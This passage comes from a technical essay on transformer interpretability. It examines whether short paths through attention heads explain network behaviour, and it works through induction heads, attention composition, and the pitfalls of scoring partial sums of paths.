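3. Run it again with the same patterns. Save the new output of each head, but add the output saved in the previous run. Record the loss.
4. Repeat step 3 until the stream includes paths of every length.

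In step 2 only the direct path reaches the readout. In the numerical example, the stream stays at (2, 4), so the first head produces (4, 6) and the second produces (1, 1.5). The next run adds these saved outputs to the stream. The final stream is then (7, 11.5), the sum of the direct path and both paths of length one. During that run the first head's saved output is already in the stream when the second head reads it, so the second head receives (6, 10) and produces (3, 4). One more run adds (4, 6) and (3, 4) to the input, which gives the full output of (9, 14).

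Each run thus includes paths with one more head than the previous run, and a network with $L$ layers needs $L + 2$ runs. The final streams are running totals of the quantities in the recurrence, starting with $M(L,0)$, then $M(L,0) + M(L,1)$, and so on. The recurrence would produce all of them in a single pass, but the algorithm of Elhage and colleagues only swaps the outputs of heads, so an experimenter can use it with an ordinary implementation of the model.

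The drop in loss from one run to the next is the marginal effect of the paths just added. Elhage and colleagues describe the effect of the two-head paths as "pretty small" and conclude that anyone trying to understand such a model should focus on the direct path and individual heads. They then divided the length-one paths by layer and found that the second-layer heads are the most worth studying.

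This is consistent with Dong and colleagues' finding that short paths account for most of a small network's performance. But the two procedures measure different things and can disagree about the same network. Suppose a model chooses between a right and a wrong answer. The direct path gives the right answer a lead of −1, the length-one paths together add 0.5, and the length-two paths add 1. The length-one paths alone would produce the right answer, but adding them to the direct path still leaves a lead of −0.5, so the model's answer stays wrong until the length-two paths are added.

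Marginal effects also depend on the order in which paths are added. In this example, the loss is 1.31 with the direct path alone, 0.97 after adding the length-one paths and 0.47 after adding the length-two paths, so the length-two paths lower the loss by 0.50. Had they been added before the length-one paths, they would have lowered it by 0.62, from 1.31 to 0.69. Elhage and colleagues always add shorter paths first. When short and long paths carry the same information, this order attributes the resulting drop in loss to the short ones.

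For the longest paths, though, the marginal effect is also the rise in loss from deleting them from the complete network, because nothing comes after them. The small effect in the two-layer model is therefore evidence that the model hardly needs its two-head paths, as long as its attention patterns stay the same. This is closer to what Dong and colleagues wanted to show than the accuracies they measured, but it comes from a network whose longest paths go through only two heads.

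### Virtual attention heads

The two-head paths in this experiment are the virtual attention heads introduced earlier, with the pattern $P_2P_1$ and the matrix $W_1W_2$. In the numerical example, each head at position two puts half its attention on each position. Multiplying the patterns gives weights of 0.75 on position one and 0.25 on position two, so the virtual head attends to position one more strongly than either head does.

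*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) explains that an earlier head's output can affect a later head's queries, keys or values. Queries and keys determine where the later head attends, and values determine what it moves. Only the connection through values creates a virtual head. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) notes that this case is simpler than the other two because it needs only matrix multiplication. Term importance analysis keeps the attention patterns fixed, so it tests only the connection through values. Elhage and colleagues stress that their result does not cover the connections through queries and keys, and they found the connection through keys to be important in the same model.

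In principle, a virtual head could combine a head that finds subjects with one that finds the previous clause, letting the model attend to "the subject of the previous clause". A model with 96 layers of 96 heads has 9,216 ordinary heads but about 42 million virtual heads, one for each pair of heads in different layers. Elhage and colleagues suggest that virtual heads may suit small jobs that need less than an ordinary head, such as tracking whether a text is in the first or third person. They speculate that virtual heads matter more in larger models.

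They measured the pairs' combined effect because there were so many pairs. They had already estimated how much each second-layer head reads from each first-layer head by comparing the size of the product of the two heads' matrices with the sizes of the individual matrices. No pair stood out for its connection through values, but many small effects could still have added up to a large one. They later found a bug in the code for this comparison, and the corrected diagram of the results shows more interaction between heads than the original. The bug affected only that diagram, not the loss measurements.

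The comparison suggests why a long path might be weak. Elhage and colleagues estimate that a typical head is between a tenth and a hundredth as wide as the residual stream, so two heads can easily use different parts of it. If the second head doesn't read the directions in which the first one writes, $W_1W_2$ is close to zero and the path through both contributes almost nothing, whatever the attention patterns are. Every extra head on a path adds another connection that may be weak. This probably matters less in Dong and colleagues' networks, where each head covers a third or half of the stream's width if the heads divide it evenly, as in the original transformer.

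*An introduction to graphical tensor notation* notes that expanding a network into paths helps only if relatively few paths, preferably short ones, account for most of the network's behavior, because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. Measuring loss by path length tests this directly. The two-layer model passes the test, but with only three path lengths it could hardly have failed badly.

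### Paths in later and larger models

Later studies have used the idea of paths in several ways, but those closest to these experiments do not repeat the test of accuracy by path length. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) comes nearest to the conclusion of Dong and colleagues. To explain why language models tolerate interventions on whole layers, it hypothesizes that skip connections let training form ensembles of relatively shallow sub-networks. It cites self-repair, in which other components compensate for a disabled one, as support. Self-repair is evidence that a model has alternative routes to the same answer, but it does not show that those routes are short.

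*Dissecting the Interplay of Attention Paths in a Statistical Mechanics Theory* (2024) defines paths as sequences of heads, much as Dong and colleagues do, and studies how they work together. Its theory covers a simplified deep attention network that learns its value weights while its query and key weights stay fixed. The network's predictions depend on a weighted sum of kernels, which measure how similar two inputs are, with one kernel for each pair of paths. A path can therefore be valuable because of how it combines with another. The researchers also shrank a trained network by using the theory to estimate each path's relevance to the whole network and pruning the less relevant paths. Dong and colleagues instead drew paths at random and grouped them only by length.

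The difference matters because averages can hide strong paths. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) assign each path a positive or negative contribution to the output, so that the contributions of all paths add up to the change in output from a baseline input. Their paths run through individual neurons, and they search for the strongest ones without listing them all. The search extends partial paths one neuron at a time, calculates an upper limit on the strength of each one's possible completions, and always continues with the partial path that has the highest limit. Once a complete path is stronger than every remaining limit, no undiscovered path can be stronger. This worked on a laptop for a 12-layer network of MLP-style layers with about $10^{28}$ paths.

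In a smaller network that recognizes handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues examined a neuron that was highly active for images of a 3 but contributed little to the score for "3". The neuron had 16,384 paths to that score, and their strong positive and negative contributions nearly cancelled. These contributions were about as large as in cases where the same neuron had a large overall effect on another digit's score.

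Similarly, the sum $M(L,k)$ of a transformer's long paths might be small because every path is weak, or because strong paths cancel. A random sample could also easily miss a few strong long paths among hundreds of weak ones. The near-chance accuracy that Dong and colleagues reported for random sets of long paths therefore does not rule out that some individual long paths predict well.

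## Why a short path is not a shallow computation

Path length counts only the heads that information passes through as values on its way to the output, not the heads that determined where those heads attend. A path with only one head can therefore depend on every layer below that head, so a network can produce its output entirely through short paths and still need its full depth.

### Queries, keys and values

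A first-layer head can influence a second-layer head through the second head's queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues call these query, key and value composition. Query and key composition change where the second head attends, and value composition changes what information that head moves.

The algebra shows why path length reflects only value composition. Write $Y = P_1XW_1$ for the first head's output, so that the second head reads $X + Y$. If $W_{QK}$ is the query matrix times the transposed key matrix, the second head's scores are, up to scaling,

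$$(X+Y)\,W_{QK}\,(X+Y)^\top = XW_{QK}X^\top + YW_{QK}X^\top + XW_{QK}Y^\top + YW_{QK}Y^\top .$$

The first term depends only on the embeddings. The second is query composition, the third is key composition, and the last involves both. All four terms contribute to the pattern $P_2$, which the sum over paths treats as fixed. Value composition is the only kind of composition with its own term in that sum, the two-head path $P_2P_1XW_1W_2$.

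A very small network shows that all three kinds can matter. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* uses a task in which the network must output whichever of two names appears only once in the input. After "John Mary Mary", the answer is "John". In a two-layer network with one head per layer, the experiment subtracted the first head's output from one input of the second head at a time. Accuracy fell by about 100% when the output was subtracted from the query input, by 93% for the value input, and by 27% for the key input.

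The network has no MLPs or normalization, so removing the first head from the values alone deletes exactly the two-head path. The network therefore depends on its longest path, but at least as much on the connection through queries. The three drops add up to far more than 100%, so they are not separate shares of the performance. The task does not require composition, because a one-layer network with two heads also solved it perfectly.

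### An induction head, step by step

Other tasks do require it. If a text contains A followed by B, and later A again, a good prediction for the next token is B. Elhage and colleagues found heads in two-layer models that make this prediction, and called them induction heads. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and copies it. If there was no earlier occurrence, it attends to the start of the text and does nothing. These heads also work on repeated sequences of random tokens, where statistics about which words go together don't help.

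A simplified version fits in two layers with one head each. The input is a start marker followed by A B C A, and every vector has three slots, which hold the current token, the previous token and the prediction. The embedding fills only the first slot, and the readout uses only the third.

1. The first head attends to the previous position and copies the token there into the previous-token slot. The position of B now also holds an A. (The start marker has no predecessor, so it gets a copy of itself.)
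2. The second head takes its queries from the current-token slot and its keys from the previous-token slot. The score is 5 if they match and 0 if they don't. For the final A, only the position of B matches.
3. The softmax gives that position a weight of 0.974 and each of the other four a weight of 0.007.
4. The second head copies the current tokens into the prediction slot, in these proportions. The readout gets almost pure B.

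The information that the token is B is at B's position from the start, and the second head takes it directly from there. The path that carries the answer therefore skips layer 1 and passes through only one head, so its length is one. But the second head can find B only through key composition, using the mark that the first head left at B's position.

In the induction heads task, the answer travels along a path of length one, but no one-layer transformer of reasonable size can produce it. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer that solves the task. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives the related limit that a single layer fails if its size is fixed or grows more slowly than the length of the sequence.

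Real induction heads are often more complicated. After correcting a bug in their composition diagram, Elhage and colleagues found that two of their model's induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

### Frozen and recomputed attention

Isolating this network's paths one at a time gives different results depending on whether attention is frozen or recomputed. The table shows what reaches the prediction slot at the final A.

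| Path | Length | Frozen attention | Recomputed attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | nothing | nothing |
| Head 1 only | 1 | nothing | nothing |
| Head 2 only | 1 | 0.974 B, 0.013 A, 0.007 each of C and start | 0.4 A, 0.2 each of B, C and start |
| Both heads | 2 | nothing | nothing |

With frozen attention, the head-2 path reuses the attention pattern from the full run, and the copy succeeds. With recomputed attention, the second head receives only the embeddings. The previous-token slot is empty, so every score is 0 and each of the five positions gets a weight of 0.2. The path then predicts A only because A occurs twice. The two-head path contributes nothing in either case because the second head doesn't read its values from the slot the first head writes to.

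Frozen attention measures whether the right content travels along a path, given where the full network attended. Here, the length-one paths are perfectly accurate and the paths of length zero and two are useless. This resembles the results of Dong and colleagues, but this network needs both its layers. Deleting the two-head path would not reduce accuracy, but switching off the first head in an ordinary run would empty the second head's keys and change the answer to A.

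Recomputing attention tests whether a path works as a network by itself. No path does in this example, because the correct answer requires the second head to compare a query from the direct path with a key from the head-1 path. Isolating either path makes that comparison impossible.

### What remains of the ensemble claim

In the induction network, removing the first head changes the output of a path that does not go through that head. This could not happen in an ordinary ensemble, so calling the network an ensemble of one-layer networks would be misleading, even though a single path of length one produces its entire prediction.

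Dong and colleagues correctly acknowledge that paths depend on one another. They note that the attention patterns all depend jointly on the input, so paths can interact when they mix tokens, and only the operations on individual tokens are independent. They also call the members of their ensemble "inter-dependent", because each head belongs to many paths. But inferring that a network is shallow because its paths are short requires this dependence to be weak, and the accuracies don't measure its strength. Elhage and colleagues are more careful and limit the conclusion from their own experiment to value composition.

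The strength of the evidence for each half of Dong and colleagues' conclusion depends on whether they froze attention or recomputed it. If they recomputed it, the success of the length-one paths is strong evidence, because each of those paths is a one-layer network applied to the embeddings, but the failure of the long paths is weak evidence. If they froze it, the failure of the long paths is stronger evidence and the success of the short paths is weaker evidence.

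Scoring the length-one paths both ways, layer by layer, would help to settle this. A six-layer network with two heads per layer has 12 such paths. The two that go through the first layer have the same attention pattern either way, because first-layer heads take only the embeddings as input. The other ten need the earlier layers if their accuracy collapses with recomputed attention, but not if they do equally well. Training a one-layer network on the same task would also show whether the task can be solved without depth. Elhage and colleagues note that variants of their algorithm, which adds paths from short to long, could isolate query or key composition.

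### Longer chains and shorter paths

The gap between path length and depth can grow without limit. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (Muşat, 2024) extends induction to a chain of lookups. With three lookups, the input might contain "C D", then "B C", then "A B", and then "A". The answer is D, because A leads to B, B leads to C and C leads to D.

The simplest solution repeats the induction step. Layer 1 marks each letter with its predecessor. At the final position, layer 2 uses A to find B, layer 3 uses B to find C, and layer 4 uses C to find D and copies it. The answer passes through one head, and would still pass through one if the chain had 30 lookups and required 31 layers.

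A faster solution does two lookups at once. In layer 2, while the final position looks up B, the position of C in "B C" attends to the D in "C D" and copies it. In layer 3, the final position uses B to locate that C and copies the D stored there. This takes three layers instead of four, but the answer passes through two heads instead of one. The four-layer circuit therefore has the shorter path, so path length doesn't reliably rank circuits by depth.

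Muşat proves a lower bound on the number of layers, assuming that one position can attend to another only if they already share some information, and that it then receives everything the other position holds. The final position has to collect every letter in the chain, and the number of letters it holds can at most triple with each layer. A chain of $D$ lookups therefore needs at least $\log_3(2D)$ layers. The bound is loose, requiring only two layers for three lookups and one for plain induction.

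Trained networks learn such circuits. Muşat trained three 12-layer networks, each with one head per layer, on three lookups and worked out their circuits by hand. Each circuit used four heads, although three would have been enough. In all three, the first head that mattered linked the two letters of a pair, much like the first head in the induction example. The rest of the circuits differed widely. In a 24-layer network trained on four lookups, the heads emerged one after another, starting with an induction head.

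However, networks with up to eight layers failed to learn three lookups unless the training targets included the intermediate letters, so it is uncertain how often ordinary training produces long chains. But Muşat also found that large language models can solve such tasks without fine-tuning. They answered questions like "a = 3. b = a. c = b. c = ?" almost perfectly with up to five equations, even though they had to give the answer directly.

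### How earlier heads shape attention in language models

The best-studied example in a language model is the sentence version of the task with names. Given "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small should continue with "Alice". Wang and colleagues (2023) identified a circuit of 26 heads for this task, and it uses all three kinds of composition:

- Previous-token heads feed the keys of induction heads, which help detect that "Bob" has occurred before.
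- Induction heads write a signal about the repetition into the values of a group called S-inhibition heads.
- S-inhibition heads change the queries of name mover heads, which steers them away from "Bob".
- Name mover heads attend to "Alice" and copy it to the output.

The last step on its own is a path of length one, but the name mover attends to "Alice" because of a chain of three earlier heads. The link from the induction heads to the S-inhibition heads is value composition. Freezing the name mover's attention pattern hides this composition too, because those values affect the output through the name mover's query.

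Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, recovered these connections from single runs of the model, without changing any of its activations. They divided the credit for a prediction among the components that contributed to it, and followed it backwards through each head's queries, keys and values. In at least 95% of cases, the expected type of earlier head appeared in the expected branch, with a median rank of 3 or better. For the name movers, an S-inhibition head was typically the strongest contributor to the queries but only the tenth strongest to the keys. The method can't show which kind of composition matters most, because it gives each branch a third of the credit by design.

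They also tested models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. For a sample of components, they estimated how strongly each one influences later heads' attention through the keys, then removed its output from the input to all later attention layers. Within a layer, removing components with higher estimates usually did more damage. Rank correlations were between 0.72 and 0.96 across this test and an analogous one on MLPs. This suggests that influence on attention patterns is a good guide to a component's importance. However, the removal affected queries, keys and values together, so the damage can't be attributed to the patterns alone.

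Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, traced how earlier heads shape individual attention scores in GPT-2 Small. Most earlier heads write at least a little into the directions that a later head reads, so listing the heads that contribute to a score is not informative. They therefore split each score into 64 terms, using the singular value decomposition of the later head's query-key matrix, and discarded the largest set of terms whose sum was zero or less. Usually no more than 20 terms remained, and often just two or three.

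They then measured how much each earlier head had written into the remaining directions, kept the smallest set of heads that accounted for 70% of the total, and repeated the procedure from those heads. The trace started from three name movers in the tenth and eleventh layers and led back to the first layer. It also showed dense connections among the eighth, ninth and tenth layers.

Removing the traced signals from the residual stream typically changed the length of the affected vector by less than 1%, but it weakened the model's preference for the correct name for almost every connection tested. Strengthening the signals had the opposite effect. This is good causal evidence that the attention of late heads depends on specific earlier heads. However, the trace leaves out MLPs, and the rule for discarding terms is a heuristic.

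Freezing attention also caused the problem from the induction example in a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after another "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". An earlier method that froze the attention patterns had traced this answer straight back to the first "Sally". They call this "not a useful explanation" because it leaves open why the model attended there.

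They filled the gap by splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, which are directions in the residual stream that often have a recognizable meaning. Earlier heads had moved information from the first "Aunt" to the first "Sally", where it formed a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. Later heads matched on this feature. When the researchers suppressed this feature only in the keys of 3–10% of the model's heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts instead. The values had not changed, so this is direct evidence that key composition can determine the answer in a production model.

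The experiment provides less evidence about value composition in large models. Kamath and colleagues inserted features at every layer to avoid the exponential growth in the number of paths, so each link in their graphs passes through at most one head. To test Elhage and colleagues' suggestion that virtual heads matter more in larger models, researchers would need a method that keeps longer sequences of heads intact.

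Other recent methods split attention scores differently. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks the query and key weights into small components and writes each score as a sum over pairs of them. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for meaningful subspaces, and can also report how much of a score those subspaces leave unexplained. But attention weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every position's score changes none of the weights. Explaining why a head attends to one position therefore also requires explaining why it doesn't attend to the others. Kamath and colleagues still had to look for this competition between positions by hand.

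Isolation can also be applied to the attention pattern. *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (2025) disabled all but one of the earlier heads that might feed a later head's keys, then measured how accurately the later head still attended. In the induction example, the second head puts 97% of its attention on B when its keys include the first head's output, and 20% when they don't. That difference measures the first head's contribution, which is counted entirely as the second head's when per-path accuracy is measured with frozen attention.

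## What the accuracy of a partial sum measures

With frozen attention, the path outputs add up to the full network's output. To score a set of paths, the experimenter chooses how many to add up, passes their sum through a readout that was trained on a different sum, keeps only the top label, and compares the share of correct labels with a baseline. Each step can make a useful path look useless or a minor one look important, though most of these problems have simple controls.

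### Coverage

Coverage is the share of all paths of a given length that a sample contains. Dong and colleagues drew samples of several sizes but compared path lengths at equal sample size, so coverage differed greatly between lengths. In their six-layer networks with two heads per layer, a sample of eight paths would cover 67% of the paths of length one and 3% of the paths of length four.

| Path length | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
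|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of paths | 12 | 60 | 160 | 240 | 192 | 64 |
| Coverage of a sample of 8 | 67% | 13% | 5% | 3% | 4% | 13% |
| Chance that it contains both of two given paths | 42% | 1.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

If only one path of length four were useful, five samples of eight paths each would all miss it 84% of the time. If two paths were useful only together, a sample would almost never contain both.

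Low coverage also lowers accuracy when no path is much more accurate than the others. Suppose each of the 240 paths of length four answers a yes-or-no question correctly 55% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote among 8 of them is right 61% of the time, and a vote among all 240 is right 94%. Real paths share heads, so their errors are correlated and the gain from adding paths would be smaller.

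Coverage can't explain the whole decline, though. There are 60 paths of length two and 64 of length six, so a sample of a given size covers about the same fraction of each. If coverage were the main cause, accuracy would recover at length six, but Dong and colleagues report that it falls consistently with length.

The number of paths available to sample may explain part of the variation between repetitions that led Dong and colleagues to discount the accuracy of the long paths in the convex hull task. That network has three heads per layer, which gives 18 paths of length one and 1,458 of length five. Samples of eight from a pool of 18 overlap heavily, so even if individual paths of both lengths were equally varied, the summed output of a sample would vary about 30% more between repetitions at length five. The variation they found at length zero was very small because there is only one such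 path to draw.

The recurrence derived earlier removes the problem by computing the complete sum for each length. Samples are still useful for showing how much individual paths differ, if the experimenter plots accuracy against sample size for each length and ends each curve at the complete set. Matching coverage instead of sample size would mean comparing 8 short paths with 160 long ones, and one readout may not work for sums of such different sizes.

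### Offset and size

Training fits the output layer to the sum of all 729 paths. A partial sum can have the wrong average or size for that layer, or carry its information in directions that don't affect the layer's output.

Experience with language models suggests that these mismatches are serious. In an attention-only network, the residual stream after layer 3 of 6 is a partial sum, made up of the 27 paths that skip the last three layers. Researchers often apply the final readout to unfinished streams, which is called the logit lens. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the resulting predictions systematically favour some words until the very end of the network. One likely reason, according to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), is that intermediate features may occupy different subspaces from the final ones. A sum of long paths is probably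 an even worse match for the readout than an unfinished stream, because it lacks the token embeddings.

The wrong average is the easiest mismatch to correct. Path isolation normally sets the missing paths to zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value and not necessarily a neutral one. Mean replacement substitutes each missing path's average output over many inputs. Since all paths add into the same stream, this takes only two averages. If $s$ is the isolated sum for one input, $\bar{s}$ its average over inputs and $\bar{x}$ the average of the full stream, the readout receives

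$$s + (\bar{x} - \bar{s}).$$

Suppose the readout has an offset of 3 points against "yes" and the missing paths always add 3 points to "yes". The isolated path adds 1 point to "yes" when the answer is "yes" and subtracts 1 when it is "no", and both answers are equally common. If the missing paths are set to zero, "yes" trails by 2 or 4 points, so the prediction is always "no" and the accuracy is 50%. If they are replaced with their means, "yes" leads by 1 point when it is the answer and trails by 1 when it is not, so the accuracy is 100%.

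Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measured how much the replacement value matters in GPT-2 Small, on the task of choosing between two names. In their account, replacing a component can do harm by deleting information about the input or by "spoofing" later computation with misleading information. To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant that does the least damage. For the median attention head or MLP, this constant did 11% as much damage as zero and 33% as much as the mean, so most of these components' apparent importance under zero or mean replacement came from the choice of value.

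Path isolation could make spoofing worse because it replaces nearly everything, but with frozen attention and no MLPs, the replacement can disturb no later computation except the readout. The best constant is then a single vector added to the partial sum. This vector is the same for every input, so it can't supply information about any particular one, and the output layer's trained weights are unchanged.

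If the readout begins with layer normalization, multiplying a partial sum by a positive constant makes practically no difference, because normalization divides the constant out. Normalization therefore scales up a path whose output is a hundredth the size of the full stream by about a hundredfold compared with the full run. The path can then score well even though its effect in the complete network is negligible. Holding the divisor at its value from the full run keeps the path at its true size, so reporting accuracy with both the recomputed and the fixed divisor would show whether a good score depends on the enlargement.

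### Fitting a new readout

Neither a constant nor a change of scale helps if the information lies in directions that the output layer ignores. The remaining control is to fit a new linear readout to the partial sum. The tuned lens does this for unfinished streams. For each layer it learns a matrix $A$ and a vector $b$, and computes the scores as

$$W_U(As + b),$$

where $W_U$ is the model's own output matrix. Training adjusts $A$ and $b$ until the predictions match the full model's output as closely as possible. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, used this method on a transformer built from units with simple, fixed meanings. The original readout couldn't decode what these units wrote in the middle layers, whereas the tuned lens revealed the computation behind a prediction several layers earlier.

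A refitted readout tests whether information is present rather than whether the network uses it, and a network can fail to use information that is present even at its last layer. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), the researchers selected trials that a model had answered incorrectly and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on its final residual stream. In one condition, the probe found the right answer 74% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reviews earlier work that removed the information probes had identified and found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the model's behaviour depends on that information.

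A further risk of matching the full model's output, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is that the learned maps may hide intermediate steps by producing predictions that resemble the final output. Fitting the new readout to the correct labels avoids using that output as the target, but a flexible probe may then learn the task itself. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) describes the usual check, a control task in which the same kind of probe learns unrelated labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its accuracy on the correct labels is due to the probe and not to the path.

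The memorization task is unusually well suited to this check because its labels are random. The experimenter could fit a linear readout on 250 of the 500 memorized sentences and test it on the other 250. The readout can't learn to predict random labels from the sentences alone, so it can succeed on the second half only if the path carries labels that the network stored.

The direct path in the sorting task would be another good test, because it appeared useless even though its input allows about 40% accuracy. If a refitted readout reached 40%, the original score would reflect a mismatch between the path's output and the original readout rather than missing information.

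*Representation in large language models* (2025) cautions that a failed probe is poor evidence that information is absent. A linear readout's failure is more informative here than usual, because the network's own readout is also linear apart from normalization. If no linear readout can extract the answer from the sum of all long paths, the output layer can't either. Chance accuracy for the long paths after refitting the readout would therefore support Dong and colleagues much more strongly than the published scores do.

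### Three paths and three rankings

The network's margin, the lead of the correct label over its rival, is the sum of the margins of the separate paths. Accuracy depends only on whether the margin is positive, so a lead of 0.1 counts as much as a lead of 3. The accuracies of separate paths therefore don't add up to the accuracy of the network, even with a perfect readout.

Suppose a network without normalization has three paths, and we test it on four inputs, two with each label. The paths contribute these margins:

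| Path | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sum | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The full network gets all four inputs right. Alone, A and B each score 50%, which is chance, and C scores 100%. Isolation therefore ranks C first, but deletion ranks it last. Without C, the margins are 2, 2, 1 and 1, so accuracy stays at 100%, whereas deleting A or B lowers accuracy by 50 points.

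The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages over both situations. It is the average gain from adding a path, taken over all the orders in which the paths could be added. For $n$ paths,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $S$ runs over all sets of paths that do not contain path $i$, and $v(S)$ is the accuracy with only the paths in $S$. With no paths, the accuracy is 50%. C gains 50 points in the two of six orders in which it comes first, and nothing otherwise. A gains 50 points in the three orders in which it comes after B, and loses 50 in the order C, A, B. B follows the same pattern. Each path gets one sixth, or 16.7 points, and together they account for the 50 points between chance and the full network.

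| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Points lost on deletion | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Shapley value, accuracy | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Average margin | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Shapley value, loss | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

All three accuracy measures are correct, but they measure different things. Path C is sufficient but not necessary, while A and B are each necessary but not sufficient. The three paths' Shapley values tie because they are computed from accuracy. When we compute them from loss instead, they differ and rank the paths in the same order as their average margins. Path C alone has a loss of 0.64, which is only slightly better than guessing (0.69) and much worse than the full network (0.20).

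Suppose A and B are long paths and C is a short one. Isolating one path at a time gives the pattern Dong and colleagues found, with the long paths at chance and the short path far above it. But the long paths supply 94% of the average margin, and their sum is correct on every input. Scoring the sum of all paths of each length, instead of averaging their individual scores, would reveal this.

*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) tested a comparison set of attention heads with near-zero relevance scores in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. With every other head set to zero, this set retained 70% of the full model's accuracy, but zeroing only this set reduced accuracy by less than 6%. A set of heads may therefore be accurate in isolation because it is redundant with other heads, or because heads that interfere with it have been removed.

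Exact Shapley values for individual paths are infeasible to compute, because 729 paths form $2^{729}$ sets. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, faced the same problem with the parts of an image classifier and estimated the values by sampling. Removing just the 30 filters with the highest estimated values effectively destroyed the classifier's accuracy, which suggests that sampling can identify the parts that matter. *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) applied Shapley values to attention heads. The values can separate harmful heads, which have negative values, from unimportant ones, which have values near zero.

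Grouping paths by length makes exact Shapley values easy to compute. A six-layer network has only seven path lengths, which form 128 sets, and the recurrence gives the sum of the paths of each length. The experimenter can add these sums in every combination and apply the readout to each total. These results would give each length's accuracy alone, the accuracy lost by deleting it, and its Shapley value.

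### Interactions between heads

With frozen attention and no normalization, the threshold is the only reason the effects of paths don't add up. When attention is recomputed, there is a second reason, because removing one head can change where others attend. Several studies of GPT-2 have measured the combined effect on the task with two names, using the score margin rather than accuracy.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removed eleven heads that help copy the correct name to the output. Removing them one at a time reduced the margin by a total of 0.67, but removing them together reduced it by 1.30. For a random set of the same size, the separate effects added up almost exactly to the joint effect, so the interaction was specific to heads that do related work. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) identified three heads that hardly mattered individually but contributed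 substantially in pairs.

How much harm a head does can also depend on other heads. Two heads in this circuit work against the correct name, and *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) found that removing one earlier head halved their harmful effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* found strong interactions between the main copying heads and their backups, whereas *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* found that each of four backup-like heads had about the same effect with or without the main group. The two studies may have measured different things, but both results are reasons not to give a head a single score without saying which other heads were active.

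### Baselines and uneven labels

An accuracy close to the majority-class baseline can mean either that a path's output doesn't depend on the input or that it carries information but makes many mistakes. In the convex hull task, about 60% of the points lie on the hull, so a path that always answers "on the hull" scores about 60%. A path that correctly classifies 40% of the hull points and 90% of the interior points gets the same score, since $0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.6$. Only the second path carries information about the answer, but comparing accuracy with the baseline doesn't distinguish the two.

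Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, is 50% for the first path and 65% for the second. For yes-or-no labels, the experimenter can also calculate how often a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. A fixed offset or a change of scale doesn't affect this measure, so it also avoids two of the readout problems.

Shuffling gives each path its own baseline. The experimenter randomly reassigns the path's outputs to different inputs and scores them again, which keeps the path's preference for one label but breaks any connection with individual inputs. The first path still scores 60% after shuffling, but the second falls from 60% to 46%, so its original score was 14 points above its baseline. Any constant that replaces the missing paths should stay in place during shuffling, because it may also favour the common label.

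*Every Component Is a Lookup* describes a related way to recognize components that act as a constant bias. Removing the task from the input changed the contributions of components that mattered for the task, but not those of bias-like components. In the example with three paths, if all four inputs had the same label, this test would show whether C responds to the task. With two inputs for each label, C must respond to the input, because a constant output can't favour the correct label every time.

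Small differences from chance should be tested statistically. The sorting test set contains 1,600 letters, so an accuracy of 12.5% has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points if the letters are treated as independent. Long paths that scored 15% would be "not much better than a random guess", but they would probably still be better than chance, and many small advantages could add up. Drawing new samples of paths does not reduce this error unless the test data also change.

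### Whether joint training is fair to every path

The gradient gives another reason to doubt that training with all heads lets each path learn "to its full effectiveness", as Dong and colleagues argue. With the usual loss, the derivative with respect to a path's score for label $k$ is

$$p_k - y_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the full network gives to label $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. This is the same for every path and does not depend on the path's own prediction.

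On the third input of the three-path example, A's margin is -1, but the network's is 1.1. Training pushes A's margin up with a strength of 0.25, the same as for B and C, which are already right. If A were trained alone, the strength would be 0.73. As the network's margin grows, the push on A weakens, even if A remains wrong.

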